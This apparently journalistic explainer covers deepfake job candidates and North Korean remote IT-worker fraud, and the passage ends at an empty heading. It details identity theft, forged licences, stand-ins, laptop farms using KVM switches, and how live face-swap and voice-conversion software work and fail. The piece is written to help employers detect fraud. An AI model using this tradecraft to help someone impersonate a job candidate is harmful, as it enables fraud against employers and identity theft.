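# How companies screen job candidates for deepfakes and fake "synthetic employees"

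## What a synthetic employee is and what was reported in July 2026

A synthetic employee, also called a synthetic insider, is a person who wins a job under a stolen or invented identity, often with the help of AI tools, and then has access to the employer's systems. The term does not include AI agents that companies deploy themselves. The problem occurs mostly in remote work, where someone can apply, be hired and get paid without meeting a colleague in person.

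In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that attackers were using cheap deepfake tools to pose as staff, and that employers were changing how they hire in response. The newspaper used the term "synthetic insider", as Teiss' *The rise of the synthetic insider* confirms, while "synthetic employees" comes from a headline about the report. According to The Next Web's *The ‘synthetic insider’*, which relays the newspaper's findings, companies are having their human resources, security, legal and IT departments vet applicants together. Adam Finkelstein of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal described this change and argued that HR should no longer handle recruitment alone for high-risk remote technical jobs.

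Tom Hegel, who studies threats for the security company SentinelOne, wants firms to examine the metadata, internet address and device behind each application, and to watch for candidates who alter their face or voice during a call. He said a live deepfake may still glitch if the interviewer asks the candidate to wave a hand or turn to one side. Once someone is hired, he advises employers to make sure the laptop goes to a real home address and to use software that flags odd behaviour on the new employee's account.

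Most of the coverage is advice on what companies should do, and nearly all of it comes from people whose firms sell related products or services. Reality Defender, whose chief technology officer spoke to the newspaper, sells deepfake detection. SentinelOne, Fortinet and Tenable sell security software, Delinea sells identity management, and Alvarez & Marsal sells advice. Their advice may still be right, and Dave Spillane of Fortinet played down the danger, saying that insider incidents are far more likely to be accidents. The same coverage cites Verizon's finding that internal actors caused 12% of about 22,000 incidents, but that figure includes all kinds of insiders. The coverage doesn't report how many employers now screen for deepfakes.

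The limited survey evidence suggests that such employers are a minority. *What HR Teams Are Seeing When It Comes to Candidate Fraud*, from Proof, a company that sells identity verification, reports that 80% of organisations do not verify a candidate's identity before making an offer. *Mitigate rising candidate fraud through identity verification*, from the recruiting software maker Greenhouse, cites a 2024 survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 7% of recruiting leaders used software to validate identity documents. Both publishers profit from the gap they describe, and neither figure measures deepfake detection specifically.

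The main example in the July coverage is a North Korean scheme that placed workers at more than 100 American companies. PYMNTS's *Fake Employees Are Banks’ Newest Insider Threat* (2026) also presents it as an example of AI impersonation at scale. The Justice Department described the case in June 2025, and again in April 2026 in *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Prosecutors described stolen identities, shell companies and rows of laptops in private homes, but the word "deepfake" appears in neither announcement. Some of the workers may have used deepfakes, but the documented scheme relied on older methods that a deepfake detector isn't designed to catch.

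### The terms

The FBI's 2022 notice on remote hiring, *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions*, defined deepfakes broadly, as any video, image or recording that someone has convincingly altered to misrepresent what a person did or said. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as a name and date of birth.) In hiring, it is more useful to limit the term to video, audio or images that AI has made or altered to show a person who is not there. Screening for deepfakes also uses terms from fraud investigation, identity checking and statistics.

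| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Face swap | Software that replaces the face in a live camera picture with another face that copies its movements |
| Voice conversion | Software that changes a speaker's voice into another voice as they talk |
| Stolen identity | An identity that belongs to a real person other than the one using it |
| Synthetic identity | An identity that someone has invented, or assembled from several people's details |
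| Stand-in | A real person who attends an interview or meeting in place of the one who will do the work |
| Facilitator | A local accomplice who lends an identity, receives equipment, attends meetings or moves money |
| Laptop farm | A home or office where a facilitator keeps company laptops running, so that workers abroad can control them and appear local |
| North Korean IT workers | Skilled workers, directed by the North Korean state, who take remote jobs under false identities and send the pay home |
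| Liveness check | A test that the face before the camera belongs to a living person who is present |
| Injection attack | Feeding fake video into a call or identity check in place of the real camera signal, often through a virtual camera (a program that other software treats as a webcam) |
| Base rate | The share of all candidates who are in fact fake |
| False positive rate | The share of honest candidates whom a check wrongly flags |

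### The kinds of dishonest candidate

Recruiters and journalists use "fake candidate" for people who do very different things. A deepfake check looks for traces of AI in a picture or a voice, so in an interview it can detect only candidates who use a live deepfake or have an avatar speak for them.

Embellishment is the mildest and most common form of candidate fraud. Kyle Lagunas, an analyst whose firm published a study of candidate fraud in the summer of 2026, told the recruiting publication ERE that he separates "lowercase" fraud from "uppercase" fraud. Lowercase fraud ranges from an inflated job title to a completely invented résumé, and the applicant just wants the job. Criminals commit uppercase fraud to get access to systems and information, and it makes up a small share of the total. Embellishers show their own face and usually give their own name, so a deepfake check correctly passes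 them.

Other candidates get their answers from a chatbot, either in written tests or on a second screen during the interview. Their video is genuine, so any signs of this will be in their answers. The line between help and cheating is hard to draw. In a survey of 3,290 job candidates in late 2024, Gartner (2025) found that 39% had used AI during the application process; of those, 54% had used it to write résumé text and 29% to answer assessment questions. Few employers tell applicants which of these uses they accept, and Lagunas could not name one careers site that does.

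A stand-in deceives the employer about who will do the work. Spokeo, an American data broker, fired a new hire within hours because the man its chief operating officer had interviewed wore a moustache and the man at orientation did not. IT Brew's *So you hired a deepfake. Now what?* opens with this story, though one man could simply have interviewed in place of another, without a deepfake. The investigations firm Nisos describes a variant in which the person on screen stays the same while someone more skilled does the technical test off camera.

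Even comparing a candidate's face with their identity documents can fail to expose fraud. The Justice Department describes one such case in *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. In March 2023 Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, a Maryland man with no experience in software development, attended an online interview himself and held up his own driving licence and passport. His face, voice and documents were all real, so a perfect deepfake detector would not have flagged him. He got the job and put remote-access software on the company's laptop for his accomplice, a foreign national living in Shenyang, China. Vong obtained work at over a dozen companies before a court sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

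Some fake employees are real people using stolen identities. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains staff in security awareness, hired one such person, a North Korean, as a software engineer. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024), by the company's founder, recounts how he passed interviews, a background check and reference checks. TechTarget quoted Sjouwerman as saying "This was a real person using a valid but stolen US-based identity", though journalists have often called the man a deepfake. In each of four video interviews, his face matched the photograph on his application, which AI had "enhanced". A check for AI manipulation might therefore have flagged the photograph, but the live video showed his real face. *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, by the security company Huntress, describes a similar case (DPRK stands for North Korea's official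 name). One suspected worker's photograph came from a stranger's account on the programming site GitHub, with the face altered.

Some candidates use live deepfakes in interviews. Fortune (2025) reported that Dawid Moczadło, a co-founder of the security company Vidoc, saw the edges of a candidate's face blur and glitch as the man moved. The man twice ignored requests to hold a hand in front of his face. IT Brew's *An AI security company’s tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026) describes a January 2026 call in which Jason Rebholz, who runs the AI security company Evoke Security, noticed that a candidate's face looked oddly soft and concluded that he was talking to a deepfake. These two cases are known because the interviewers, who both work in security, noticed something wrong. Successful deepfakes are reported less often, but HCAMag's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real*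 describes an experiment in which Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, won two job offers using live deepfakes. The second time, a program also fed him answers, which shows that one candidate can belong to several of these kinds at once.

The last case is the avatar, where software produces the face and voice and, in the full version, the answers too. Semafor's *AI avatars enter the job interview* (2026) reports that Lana Kersanava, a recruiter in Sydney, met three in six months and disqualified them. The avatars copied the applicants' own voices and looks, and all three applicants were non-native English speakers who wanted English-speaking jobs. The Next Web's *Recruiters are using AI avatars to run interviews* draws a fair distinction between covering a language gap and faking a work history. An applicant like this may be exactly who they claim to be, in which case a deepfake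 check should still flag the avatar even though the applicant isn't a synthetic employee.

### From the first warnings to 2026

In May 2022, the FBI, the Treasury and the State Department published an advisory on North Korean IT workers. In June, the FBI published a separate notice on deepfakes that does not mention North Korea. It reported a rise in complaints about people who used deepfakes and stolen personal details to apply for remote jobs, mostly in programming, databases and other IT work. Interviewers had noticed lip movements that did not match the words, and coughs or sneezes that they could hear but not see. The FBI left the cause open, writing of "voice spoofing, or potentially voice deepfakes", and did not give the number of complaints.

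Advice for employers appeared almost immediately. In August 2022 SHRM, the American association for HR professionals, published a recruiter's suggestion that suspicious interviewers ask the candidate to stand up or turn their chair away from the camera, because this may reveal the edges of a fake face. Hegel gave much the same advice four years later.

Meanwhile, hiring moved online. Lagunas blames employers for automating decisions, cutting recruiting staff and adding virtual interviews at the same time, which left fewer people to notice anything wrong.

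The North Korean cases then made fake candidates a concern for prosecutors as well as recruiters. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms across 16 states. In April 2026 it announced prison sentences of 108 and 92 months for two Americans who had helped run the scheme. On 31 July 2026 eleven governments (listed by the law firm Baker McKenzie) issued a joint warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). It includes apparently manipulated video among many signs that a worker may be part of the scheme.

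### Why a login is worth more than a break-in

An outsider who wants a company's data has to find a flaw in its software or steal a password, then move around the network without setting off an alarm. A new employee skips those steps because the employer opens their account, sends them a laptop and asks colleagues to help them. Vong's job was on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency authorised him to receive an identity card for government buildings and systems. In TechRadar's *Do you really know who is on your payroll?*, the chief executive of the security vendor FARx describes attackers as moving from "breaking in" to "logging in".

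These jobs also tend to give access to sensitive information. Some of those in the FBI's 2022 complaints included access to customers' personal data, financial records or company databases. PYMNTS points out that a bank employee may be able to read fraud-detection models, payment system designs and internal controls, and study them for months before anything visible happens. Some companies do monitor for unusual copying, so PYMNTS goes too far when it says that reading such material triggers no alert, but the monitoring has to distinguish one employee's theft from everyone else's ordinary work.

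A synthetic employee also draws a salary from the first month, while a hacker earns nothing until a theft succeeds. Many North Korean IT workers take these jobs mainly for the pay, and US agencies say some earn up to $300,000 a year.

Fake employees also gain trust, and with it more access, the longer they stay. According to an indictment that the Justice Department unsealed in June 2025, a North Korean named Kim Kwang Jin joined a blockchain company in Atlanta under a stolen identity in about December 2020. The company came to trust him and assigned him to projects involving its cryptocurrency. Prosecutors allege that in March 2022 he rewrote the code of two of its smart contracts, the programs that control how funds move on a blockchain, and sent himself about $740,000.

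## How a fake candidate gets and keeps a remote job

In an indictment, the Justice Department accuses Kim Kwang Jin of stealing from his employer in Atlanta and alleges that he was part of a team of North Koreans who travelled to the United Arab Emirates and worked there together. Groups like this divide the work of getting and keeping jobs among people in several countries, and they now use AI at almost every stage.

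The most detailed public account of such a group comes from Nisos. In June 2025, someone claiming to be an engineer in Florida applied to the firm for a remote job as an AI architect. The résumé mirrored the job advertisement, and Nisos noticed that it listed years of experience with tools that had not existed for that long. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* describes how the firm then worked with law enforcement and used the applicant as an unwitting source for several months. The applicant belonged to a cell of up to 22 operatives, with team leads, a manager and an administrator above them. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* attributes the cell to the North Korean state with high confidence, based on its tools, methods and payments. Nisos is less sure where the cell's members were, though at least three operatives mentioned a place that is probably Taraksan, a thinly populated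 mountain in North Korea.

AI companies have seen other parts of the business, but none of them sees a whole operation. OpenAI and Anthropic have described what suspected workers asked their chatbots to do, and Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts linked to fraudulent IT workers. In its June 2025 case study, *Deceptive Employment Scheme*, OpenAI says it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, or how well their applications did.

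### Obtaining an identity

The operatives in the Nisos cell usually built a persona around a real person. They bought details and accounts from brokers, one of them on the messaging service Telegram, for $20 to $200 an item. They then tested Social Security numbers on a public website, checked whether the person had registered for Selective Service (the American draft register) and searched for the name on TruthFinder, which sells background reports. The email address and LinkedIn account were usually new, and the operative controlled both.

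The cell's operatives applied for driving licences through state motor vehicle websites and had the cards sent to American accomplices. They then digitally altered the photograph to match whoever would attend the interview or take the drug test, and used barcode-reading software to check that the altered licence scanned correctly.

AI makes this kind of forgery easier. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that a group it calls Jasper Sleet used the app Faceswap to put North Korean workers' faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished headshots for résumés. The group sometimes used one photograph, slightly altered, for several personas. It also asked chatbots for lists of names to suit a given nationality and plausible email addresses to match. As with the enhanced photograph at KnowBe4, these fakes are in the paperwork, not the live video.

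Other identities come from people who lend them. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025), an earlier case study with the same title, describes social media posts seeking people willing to let an applicant use their identity to pass a background check. The posts were written with OpenAI's models. Some people who responded may not have understood what they were joining.

Job seekers are another source of identities, because North Koreans also pose as recruiters. Reuters' *How North Korean hackers are using fake job offers to steal cryptocurrency* (2025) found this so common in the cryptocurrency industry that applicants now regularly screen recruiters. One campaign, Contagious Interview, sends software developers coding tests that contain hidden malware. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), outside researchers have counted more than 140 victims. Anthropic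 banned two accounts from this campaign in October 2024 before they had issued any prompts. According to a September 2026 advisory on WaterPlum, a North Korean group that uses fake recruiters, the attackers steal identity documents from infected devices and reuse them later.

### Building a career and people to vouch for it

AI probably saves fake candidates the most labour on the résumé. In February 2025 OpenAI described users who manually used its models to produce false work histories, one persona at a time. By June it had found a core group trying to automate this work by combining a persona, a skills template and the text of a job advertisement. Microsoft saw Jasper Sleet use AI to extract the required skills from job postings.

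Anthropic has published examples, simulated to resemble real requests, that suggest how little some users knew about the people they claimed to be. In one, a user asks whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science. In another, a user asks which country the name Isabella Martinez suggests. In a third, a user wants a career summary in simple English, without words that sound like AI.

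A fake candidate also needs someone to confirm their work history. Operatives in the Nisos cell used their personas to give references for each other. They also set up a website for a fictitious company, although Nisos found no sign that they used it. OpenAI saw users of its chatbot generate extra personas solely to recommend the applicant. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, the two Americans sentenced in April 2026, registered shell companies with bank accounts. According to the Justice Department, the companies had no employees or operations.

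A fake candidate can get a strong reference without AI if an accomplice already works at the company. Prosecutors allege that a Serbian cryptocurrency company hired one of Kim's co-defendants under the name "Bryan Cho" in about May 2021, and later hired another member of the group, "Peter Xiao", on Cho's recommendation.

### Applying in bulk

Microsoft (2026) describes how such applicants systematically search company career sites and outside hiring portals for open technical roles. In the Nisos cell, team leads ran this search. They set priorities, ruled out certain employers and pushed for a high volume of applications, while the operatives used résumé generators and recorded their results on a shared dashboard. More than 70% of the jobs the cell pursued were in software engineering, development or data. It avoided cybersecurity roles, where colleagues might have recognised the scheme.

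Nisos (2026) published the results for December 2024 to September 2025. The applications and offers are minimum figures.

| Stage | Whole cell | Average per operative | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | 7,586 | – |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 984 | 13%, or about 1 in 8 |
| Job offers | 76 | 3.5 | 0.35%, or about 1 in 285 |

It took about 2,200 applications to produce one offer, a rate of 0.046%. Nisos's own blog post gives the rate as 0.35%, but that is the share of interviews that led to an offer. Over roughly nine months, each operative would have sent about 28 applications a day and had about five interviews every working day.

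Employers stopped most of these candidates at the application stage, where at least about 145,000 applications never led to a conversation. But the interview stage was harder to pass. The public figures do not separate first calls from later rounds, so the number of people interviewed is unclear. If a typical candidate had three interviews before a decision, the 21,645 interviews would represent only about 7,200 candidates. The interview stage would still be harder to pass, since about 1 in 23 applications would have led to an interview and about 1 in 95 people interviewed would have received an offer.

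On these numbers, ordinary selection removed nearly all of the candidates, whether or not anyone realised they were fake. Nisos does not say how often suspicion played a part. A company may also turn someone down because the answers were weak, another applicant was better or the post had gone, and most honest applications for remote technical jobs fail too. The few fake candidates who remained had already persuaded an employer, so an identity check just before or after the offer would have had to cover dozens of people instead of tens of thousands.

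Ordinary selection takes a lot of employers' time, however. They held about 285 interviews for every offer the cell received. If fewer applications led to interviews, the cell could send more, which automated résumés made easy, but a person still had to sit through each interview. The potential pay was large enough to justify the effort. Salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $230,000, so the 76 jobs would have paid between $4 million and $17 million a year if the cell had taken and kept them all. The published figures don't include how many of the 76 offers led to a first day at work.

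Like the Nisos cell, a group that the security company Recorded Future calls PurpleDelta relied on volume. Salivio's *North Korean-linked fraud targets 1,100 remote jobs* (2026) reports that Recorded Future traced at least 22 false personas to the group. PurpleDelta applied to more than 1,100 companies and sent up to 60 applications a day across at least eight recruitment platforms. Recorded Future published this in August 2026, but OffSeq's *Fraudulent Employment Operations* dates the activity to late 2024 and early 2025, so the two groups were active during some of the same period.

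The FBI (2025) warns that these workers commonly come in as contractors through a third-party company, in which case the business that gives them access may never have interviewed them. OpenAI also found signs that the core group had hired other people to carry out application tasks, including operators in Africa who posed as the applicants.

### Getting through the interview

The cell handled interviews in two main ways. In one, an American accomplice appeared on camera while an operative supplied the technical answers remotely. In the other, the operative took the call and read answers from ChatGPT, displayed as a transparent layer over the video window so his eyes stayed on the interviewer. Operatives practised their accents with training apps and kept detailed calendars because several personas could have interviews at the same time. PurpleDelta's workers used AI to transcribe the interviewer's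 questions.

Nisos's public accounts describe the cell's use of stand-ins, prompts and altered photographs in some detail but do not mention deepfake video. This suggests that the cell mostly used real faces to get interviews and offers, either the operative's own or an accomplice's.

Other North Korean groups do use deepfakes. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025) reports that interviewers have recorded suspected North Korean personas using live deepfake video. Investigators at the security company CrowdStrike told Fortune (2025) that they had seen workers search for face-swapping applications and pay premium prices for deepfake services during operations. One attraction is that the same operator could interview for a job several times with different faces. Microsoft has observed Jasper Sleet using voice-changing software to hide an accent. OpenAI found no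 use of its own speech-to-speech tools in the accounts it banned in early 2025, though some of the users it banned later had researched ways to feed other video into a live call.

A stand-in can turn up in person, which software cannot do. According to the FBI's joint alert with ten other governments, accomplices now attend interviews on behalf of North Korean workers and sometimes meet the client face to face to win trust. An in-person interview defeats a face swap, but if an accomplice attends, the employer still doesn't know who will do the work.

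### Passing the background check

A standard background check compares the details a candidate supplies with official and commercial records. If those details belong to a real person with a clean history, they match. The worker at KnowBe4 got through this way, and it is why the Nisos cell tested each identity on public databases before using it. The cell's references also checked out, because other members were answering the questions.

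For drug tests, the cell depended on its American accomplices, whom it called "natives", and paid them $300 to take a test in the persona's name. Its recruiters found natives on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, and often approached people who were short of money. AI can write the advertisement, as OpenAI saw, and help forge the paperwork, but a person still has to take the test.

### Receiving the laptop

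Employers normally mail a new remote employee a laptop, and the delivery address and internet connection then indicate where that person lives. A worker in China can't accept a parcel in New Jersey, so a facilitator there accepts it for him. The Nisos cell routinely asked companies to ship equipment to an address other than the persona's listed home.

At the laptop farm, the facilitator plugs the machine in and joins it to the home internet connection, so the employer sees a login from an American house. Many then attach a KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) switch, which sends the laptop's screen to the distant worker and passes back his keystrokes and mouse movements. The laptop detects it as an ordinary monitor and keyboard, so the switch can work without a remote-access program that security software could find. The Nisos cell used a type called PiKVM, along with Tailscale, a service that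 joined laptops at different farms into one encrypted private network. Vong, the Maryland man who held up his own passport, installed remote-access software instead.

AI helps set up the laptops. Some OpenAI users asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country and how to get around its security software. They also asked for code to keep a computer awake or move its mouse automatically. A laptop farm still needs someone at the address to unpack the laptops.

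In June 2025 the Justice Department reported searches of 29 laptop farm sites, a total that matches two operations combined. In October 2024 agents searched eight locations in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. Between 10 and 17 June 2025 the FBI searched another 21 premises in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops, an average of six to seven per address. Many of these farms would have fitted on a couple of desks. The authorities also seized 21 websites and 29 bank accounts.

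Kejia Wang's network was bigger. He supervised at least five other facilitators, who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. In 2023 he travelled to China twice to meet his contacts, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. From about 2021 to October 2024, the scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans and brought in over $5 million. It cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses. Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four other facilitators received nearly $700,000, about 14% of the revenue.

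Kejia Wang pleaded guilty in September 2025 and Zhenxing Wang in January 2026. The judge ordered them to forfeit a combined $600,000 in addition to their prison terms. The Justice Department lists further sentencings of facilitators in July and December 2025 and in February and March 2026. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025) also reports four guilty pleas and more than $15 million in civil forfeitures, which the department announced in November 2025. The courts have mostly convicted people on the American side of these schemes. The other eight defendants in the Wang case were still at large in April 2026, and the State Department was offering up to $5 million for information.

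### Doing the work

Nisos found at least three working arrangements in the cell. Sometimes the American accomplice posed as the employee while the operative did the work, and they probably split the salary equally. Sometimes the operative did both. Operatives also passed work to an outside contractor, whom they called a "bidder", which made it easier to hold several jobs at once. Each operative ran between one and four personas.

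Once hired, fake employees use AI daily. Anthropic judged that about 80% of the suspected workers' use of its chatbot, Claude, was consistent with already having a job. Work on the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, general programming 26% and interview preparation 10%. The users also needed help with office life. Anthropic's simulated examples include questions about how to use Outlook, what "^_^" means and how to understand a colleague's message about a picnic.

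Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude, and that North Korea no longer needs to train people for years before it sends them out. That may be too strong, because the joint alert of July 2026 describes the workers as often highly skilled, and Anthropic saw only their questions to its chatbot, which reveal more about what they can't do than about what they can. Heavy use of AI is weak evidence, since, as Microsoft points out, many honest employees also ask a chatbot to help them answer an email. The workers' very basic questions are better evidence that at least some people with weak skills now hold engineering jobs, which suggests that an employer can't rely on poor work to expose them.

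People still have to manage the deception. OpenAI's users asked for excuses for avoiding video calls, working at odd hours or logging in from a country they weren't supposed to be in. Operatives in the Nisos cell wrote to each other only in English and used three-letter initials as names, so that a leaked message would reveal as little as possible. Teamwork has another weakness, according to the joint alert, because different people may answer under the same name at different times of day. The Nisos cell worked mostly to earn salaries, but other workers have used the same kind of access for theft and extortion.

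### Moving the pay

The worker then has to get the salary out of the country without revealing where it is going. According to the joint alert, many workers avoid direct deposit and ask for cryptocurrency or a money transfer service. In many other cases, the employer pays into a third party's bank account, and the account holder keeps a fee and sends the rest abroad. The Wangs' shell companies received millions of dollars from employers and passed much of it overseas. The 29 accounts that authorities seized in June 2025 held only tens of thousands of dollars by then.

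Facilitators get paid too, and the Nisos cell often paid its natives in cryptocurrency. Investigators can sometimes trace such payments. In June 2025 the Justice Department filed a civil complaint to seize more than $7.74 million that it linked to illegal IT work for North Korea. AI plays a small part at this stage, although OpenAI noticed what looked like contractors using ChatGPT to ask the core group about their pay.

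### Europe and Japan

North Korean workers have held jobs in Europe for years, as the Serbian case shows, but the effort there seems to have grown from late 2024. Collier (2025) reported in *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale*, written for Google's threat intelligence group, that active operations in Europe had increased. One worker ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States, applied to European defence companies and government bodies, and used some personas to vouch for others. Google also found that workers had sought jobs in Germany and Portugal and had worked on British projects ranging from ordinary websites to blockchain and AI applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's Fake IT Worker Scheme Sets Sights on Europe* reported that the workers had logins for European job sites.

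Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Fortune in August 2025 that the scheme had spread beyond the United States as prosecutors there pursued facilitators and companies tightened their hiring, which may partly explain the spread. His team was investigating about one incident a day, and laptop farms had started to appear abroad.

There is less public detail about Japan. Some of the workers whom Google studied claimed to be Japanese. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in August 2025 Japan joined the United States and South Korea in a statement about workers who win freelance contracts in North America, Europe and East Asia. Japan also signed the alert of July 2026, along with five European countries. The alert gives no number of Japanese victims, but it warns that hiring and paying these workers may break Japanese law. Much of its advice is for the online platforms where freelancers find clients,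 which it tells to look for several accounts that share one identity document, or a bank account in a different name from the user's. It also lists clumsy machine translation as a sign that someone is lying about their nationality, but notes that a language model can now write a convincing profile in the worker's second language.

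## How a live face and voice are faked in an interview

Many fake candidates avoid the difficulties of a live deepfake by putting a real person in front of the camera, as the Nisos cell seems to have done. Those who use a deepfake have to change the picture, and often the voice, during the conversation. The software has a fraction of a second to draw each frame and can't go back to correct it.

### Replacing the face

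A live face swap starts with the video from the candidate's webcam. In each frame, the software finds the face and its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and points along the lips and jaw. Their positions show how large the face is, which way it is turned and whether the mouth is open.

A neural network trained on many faces then draws the new face. It takes the identity from a reference picture and the rest from the webcam, including the angle of the head, the expression, the direction of the eyes and the lighting. Early systems needed separate training for every pair of faces, according to *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new live system. Later ones can work from a single picture of a face they were not trained on, even the face of a person who does not exist.

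Next, the software blends the new face into the original frame. A mask gives each pixel a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, and the blended pixel is *w* × new face + (1 − *w*) × original frame. The weight is 1 in the middle of the face and falls gradually to 0 outside it, which hides the join. The hair, neck, hands and background usually still come from the original frame.

Finally, a virtual camera passes the finished picture to the call. It appears beside the real camera in the call program's list of cameras. Many people use virtual cameras for harmless reasons, such as adding graphics to a presentation, so having one installed is weak evidence of fraud. Attackers can also use a virtual camera for an injection attack on an automated identity check.

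At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives about every 33 milliseconds. If the software can't keep up, it has to skip frames, and the movement looks jerky. But software that works on several frames at once can finish one every 33 milliseconds even if each frame takes 50 milliseconds to process. Luo and colleagues tested a widely used older system on one powerful consumer graphics card, and it managed 28.6 frames a second with a delay of about 50 milliseconds.

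### Changing the voice

Voice conversion works similarly, but on short pieces of sound. *Zero-VC* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three main parts. One network turns each 20 milliseconds of speech into numbers that represent the words and intonation. Another computes a description of the target voice from a short recording. A third combines the two and generates the same speech in the target voice.

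The difficulty is separating what someone says from their voice. If too much of the original voice gets through the first network, the listener can still hear the real speaker. To limit how much gets through, Li and colleagues trained their system on speech that another program had already disguised. On a scale where identical voices score 1, the converted speech scored 0.52 for similarity to the target and 0.17 for similarity to the real speaker. A speech recogniser got about 4% of the words wrong.

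This system is designed to keep the speaker's intonation, so it may also keep much of their accent, although Li and colleagues did not test that. Jasper Sleet wanted a new voice to hide an accent, but a new voice alone may not be enough.

The sound is delayed too, because the software has to collect a piece of speech before converting it. Some systems also wait for a little of the speech that follows. *RT-VC* (2025) reports a total delay of 61.4 milliseconds, made up of 32 waiting for later sound, 15 collecting the piece and 14.4 processing it. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports 77.1 milliseconds. The system in *MeanVC* (2025) uses longer pieces of 160 milliseconds and takes another 51.5 to process each, for a total of about 212. Li and colleagues removed the wait for later sound, which leaves 20 milliseconds plus processing time.

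### Keeping lips and sound together

Lips and sound go out of sync when one takes longer to process than the other. Suppose the face swap takes 50 milliseconds. With the 61-millisecond voice system, the sound arrives 11 milliseconds after the matching picture, which an interviewer is unlikely to notice. With the 212-millisecond system, it arrives about 160 milliseconds late. If the candidate changes only their face, the voice arrives 50 milliseconds early.

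Delaying the faster signal to match the slower one closes a steady gap between sound and picture but makes every answer arrive later. A varying gap is harder to close, and it can appear whenever the computer takes longer to process some frames than others. Another Fortune (2025) article reports that the sound and picture didn't quite match in the interview that Dawid Moczadło of Vidoc recorded. A poor internet connection can cause the same mismatch for an honest candidate.

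### Where the picture breaks down

Most of a face swap's weak points come from how it works. A hand across the face covers some of the landmarks, and the network has to draw the new face around the hand. In profile, half the landmarks are hidden. During a fast turn, the face may have moved by the time the software has located it. When the light changes, the new face has to change with the real neck and the room, and any mismatch shows at the edges.

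Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw several of these faults in a live deepfake it made in 2025. Fast head movements, sudden changes of light and a hand passing over the face disturbed the picture, and the hand movement exposed the deepfake most effectively. Moczadło noticed that the shading on his candidate's skin changed as the man moved.

A similar fault reportedly appeared in October 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *Deepfake job candidate* (2026) relays a Michigan recruiter's account of a colleague who saw a second, ghostly pair of glasses smeared across a candidate's cheeks. When asked to put a hand in front of his face, the candidate held it beside his face instead. The story comes from the recruiter's post on X, and the site could not verify it.

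Newer systems have reduced some of these weaknesses. Many older ones treat each frame as a separate picture, which *VFace* (2026) identifies as a cause of instability in video. Luo and colleagues' system also uses its own most recent frames to draw the next ones. They compared its errors with those of the older system on short videos.

| Measure | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 28.6 | 21.2 |
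| Processing delay | 0.05 seconds | 1.78 seconds |
| Error in head angle | 6.08 | 5.35 |
| Error in expression | 2.62 | 2.48 |
| Error in lighting | 0.252 | 0.242 |
| Likeness to the new face (1 = identical) | 0.735 | 0.577 |

The error in head angle fell by 12%, but the error in lighting fell by only 4%. On longer videos, the error in head angle fell by about 5%. These are averages over recorded clips, and Luo and colleagues give no separate results for profile views or fast movement. They also show examples in which a partly covered face stays stable, which suggests progress but doesn't establish how the system would cope if an interviewer asked someone to move a hand across their face.

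The new system is also much slower to respond. It processes roughly three dozen frames at a time, so the delay in a live call would exceed 1.78 seconds because the software must first wait for those frames to arrive. When Luo and colleagues tried much smaller batches, the processing delay fell to 0.35 seconds, but the speed dropped to about 11 frames a second and the errors in head angle and lighting rose. An interviewer might notice that every reply comes late even without seeing a flaw in the face.

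The weaker likeness may matter less in hiring than in a film, because an interviewer who sees an invented face has no real person to compare it with. It would matter if someone checked the video against an identity document.

These limits may not last, as the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) expects more convincing face swaps within 12 to 15 months. So far, there is evidence that face swaps handle head angles better and lighting somewhat better, but the evidence of improvement with hands comes from selected examples.

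### Unit 42's 70-minute test

Unit 42 made its deepfake to find out how quickly a beginner could do it. One researcher with no experience of image manipulation used free software and a five-year-old computer with a graphics card from late 2020. The researcher got instructions from an AI search engine and made each new face from a single AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person.

After 70 minutes, the researcher had a live deepfake and could switch between several identities. Setting up the virtual camera took the longest. With a little more time and a much more powerful graphics card, the same process produced a sharper, more convincing picture.

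The test shows that a live face swap no longer requires expertise or much money. No employer took part, so it doesn't show whether the fake would deceive interviewers, pass hiring checks or win anyone a job. Unit 42's write-up describes a fake face but no fake voice, documents or work history. The Next Web cited the test as evidence that a beginner can build a fake candidate "capable of passing a video interview" in 70 minutes, which goes beyond what Unit 42 tested.

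Unit 42 plausibly suggests that a North Korean worker with good technical skills might want a false face to stay off wanted notices and out of security bulletins, where a future employer might recognise him. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells services against insider threats and benefits if the danger looks serious, but the basic finding is easy to believe because the researcher used modest equipment.

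### Jake Moore's two job offers

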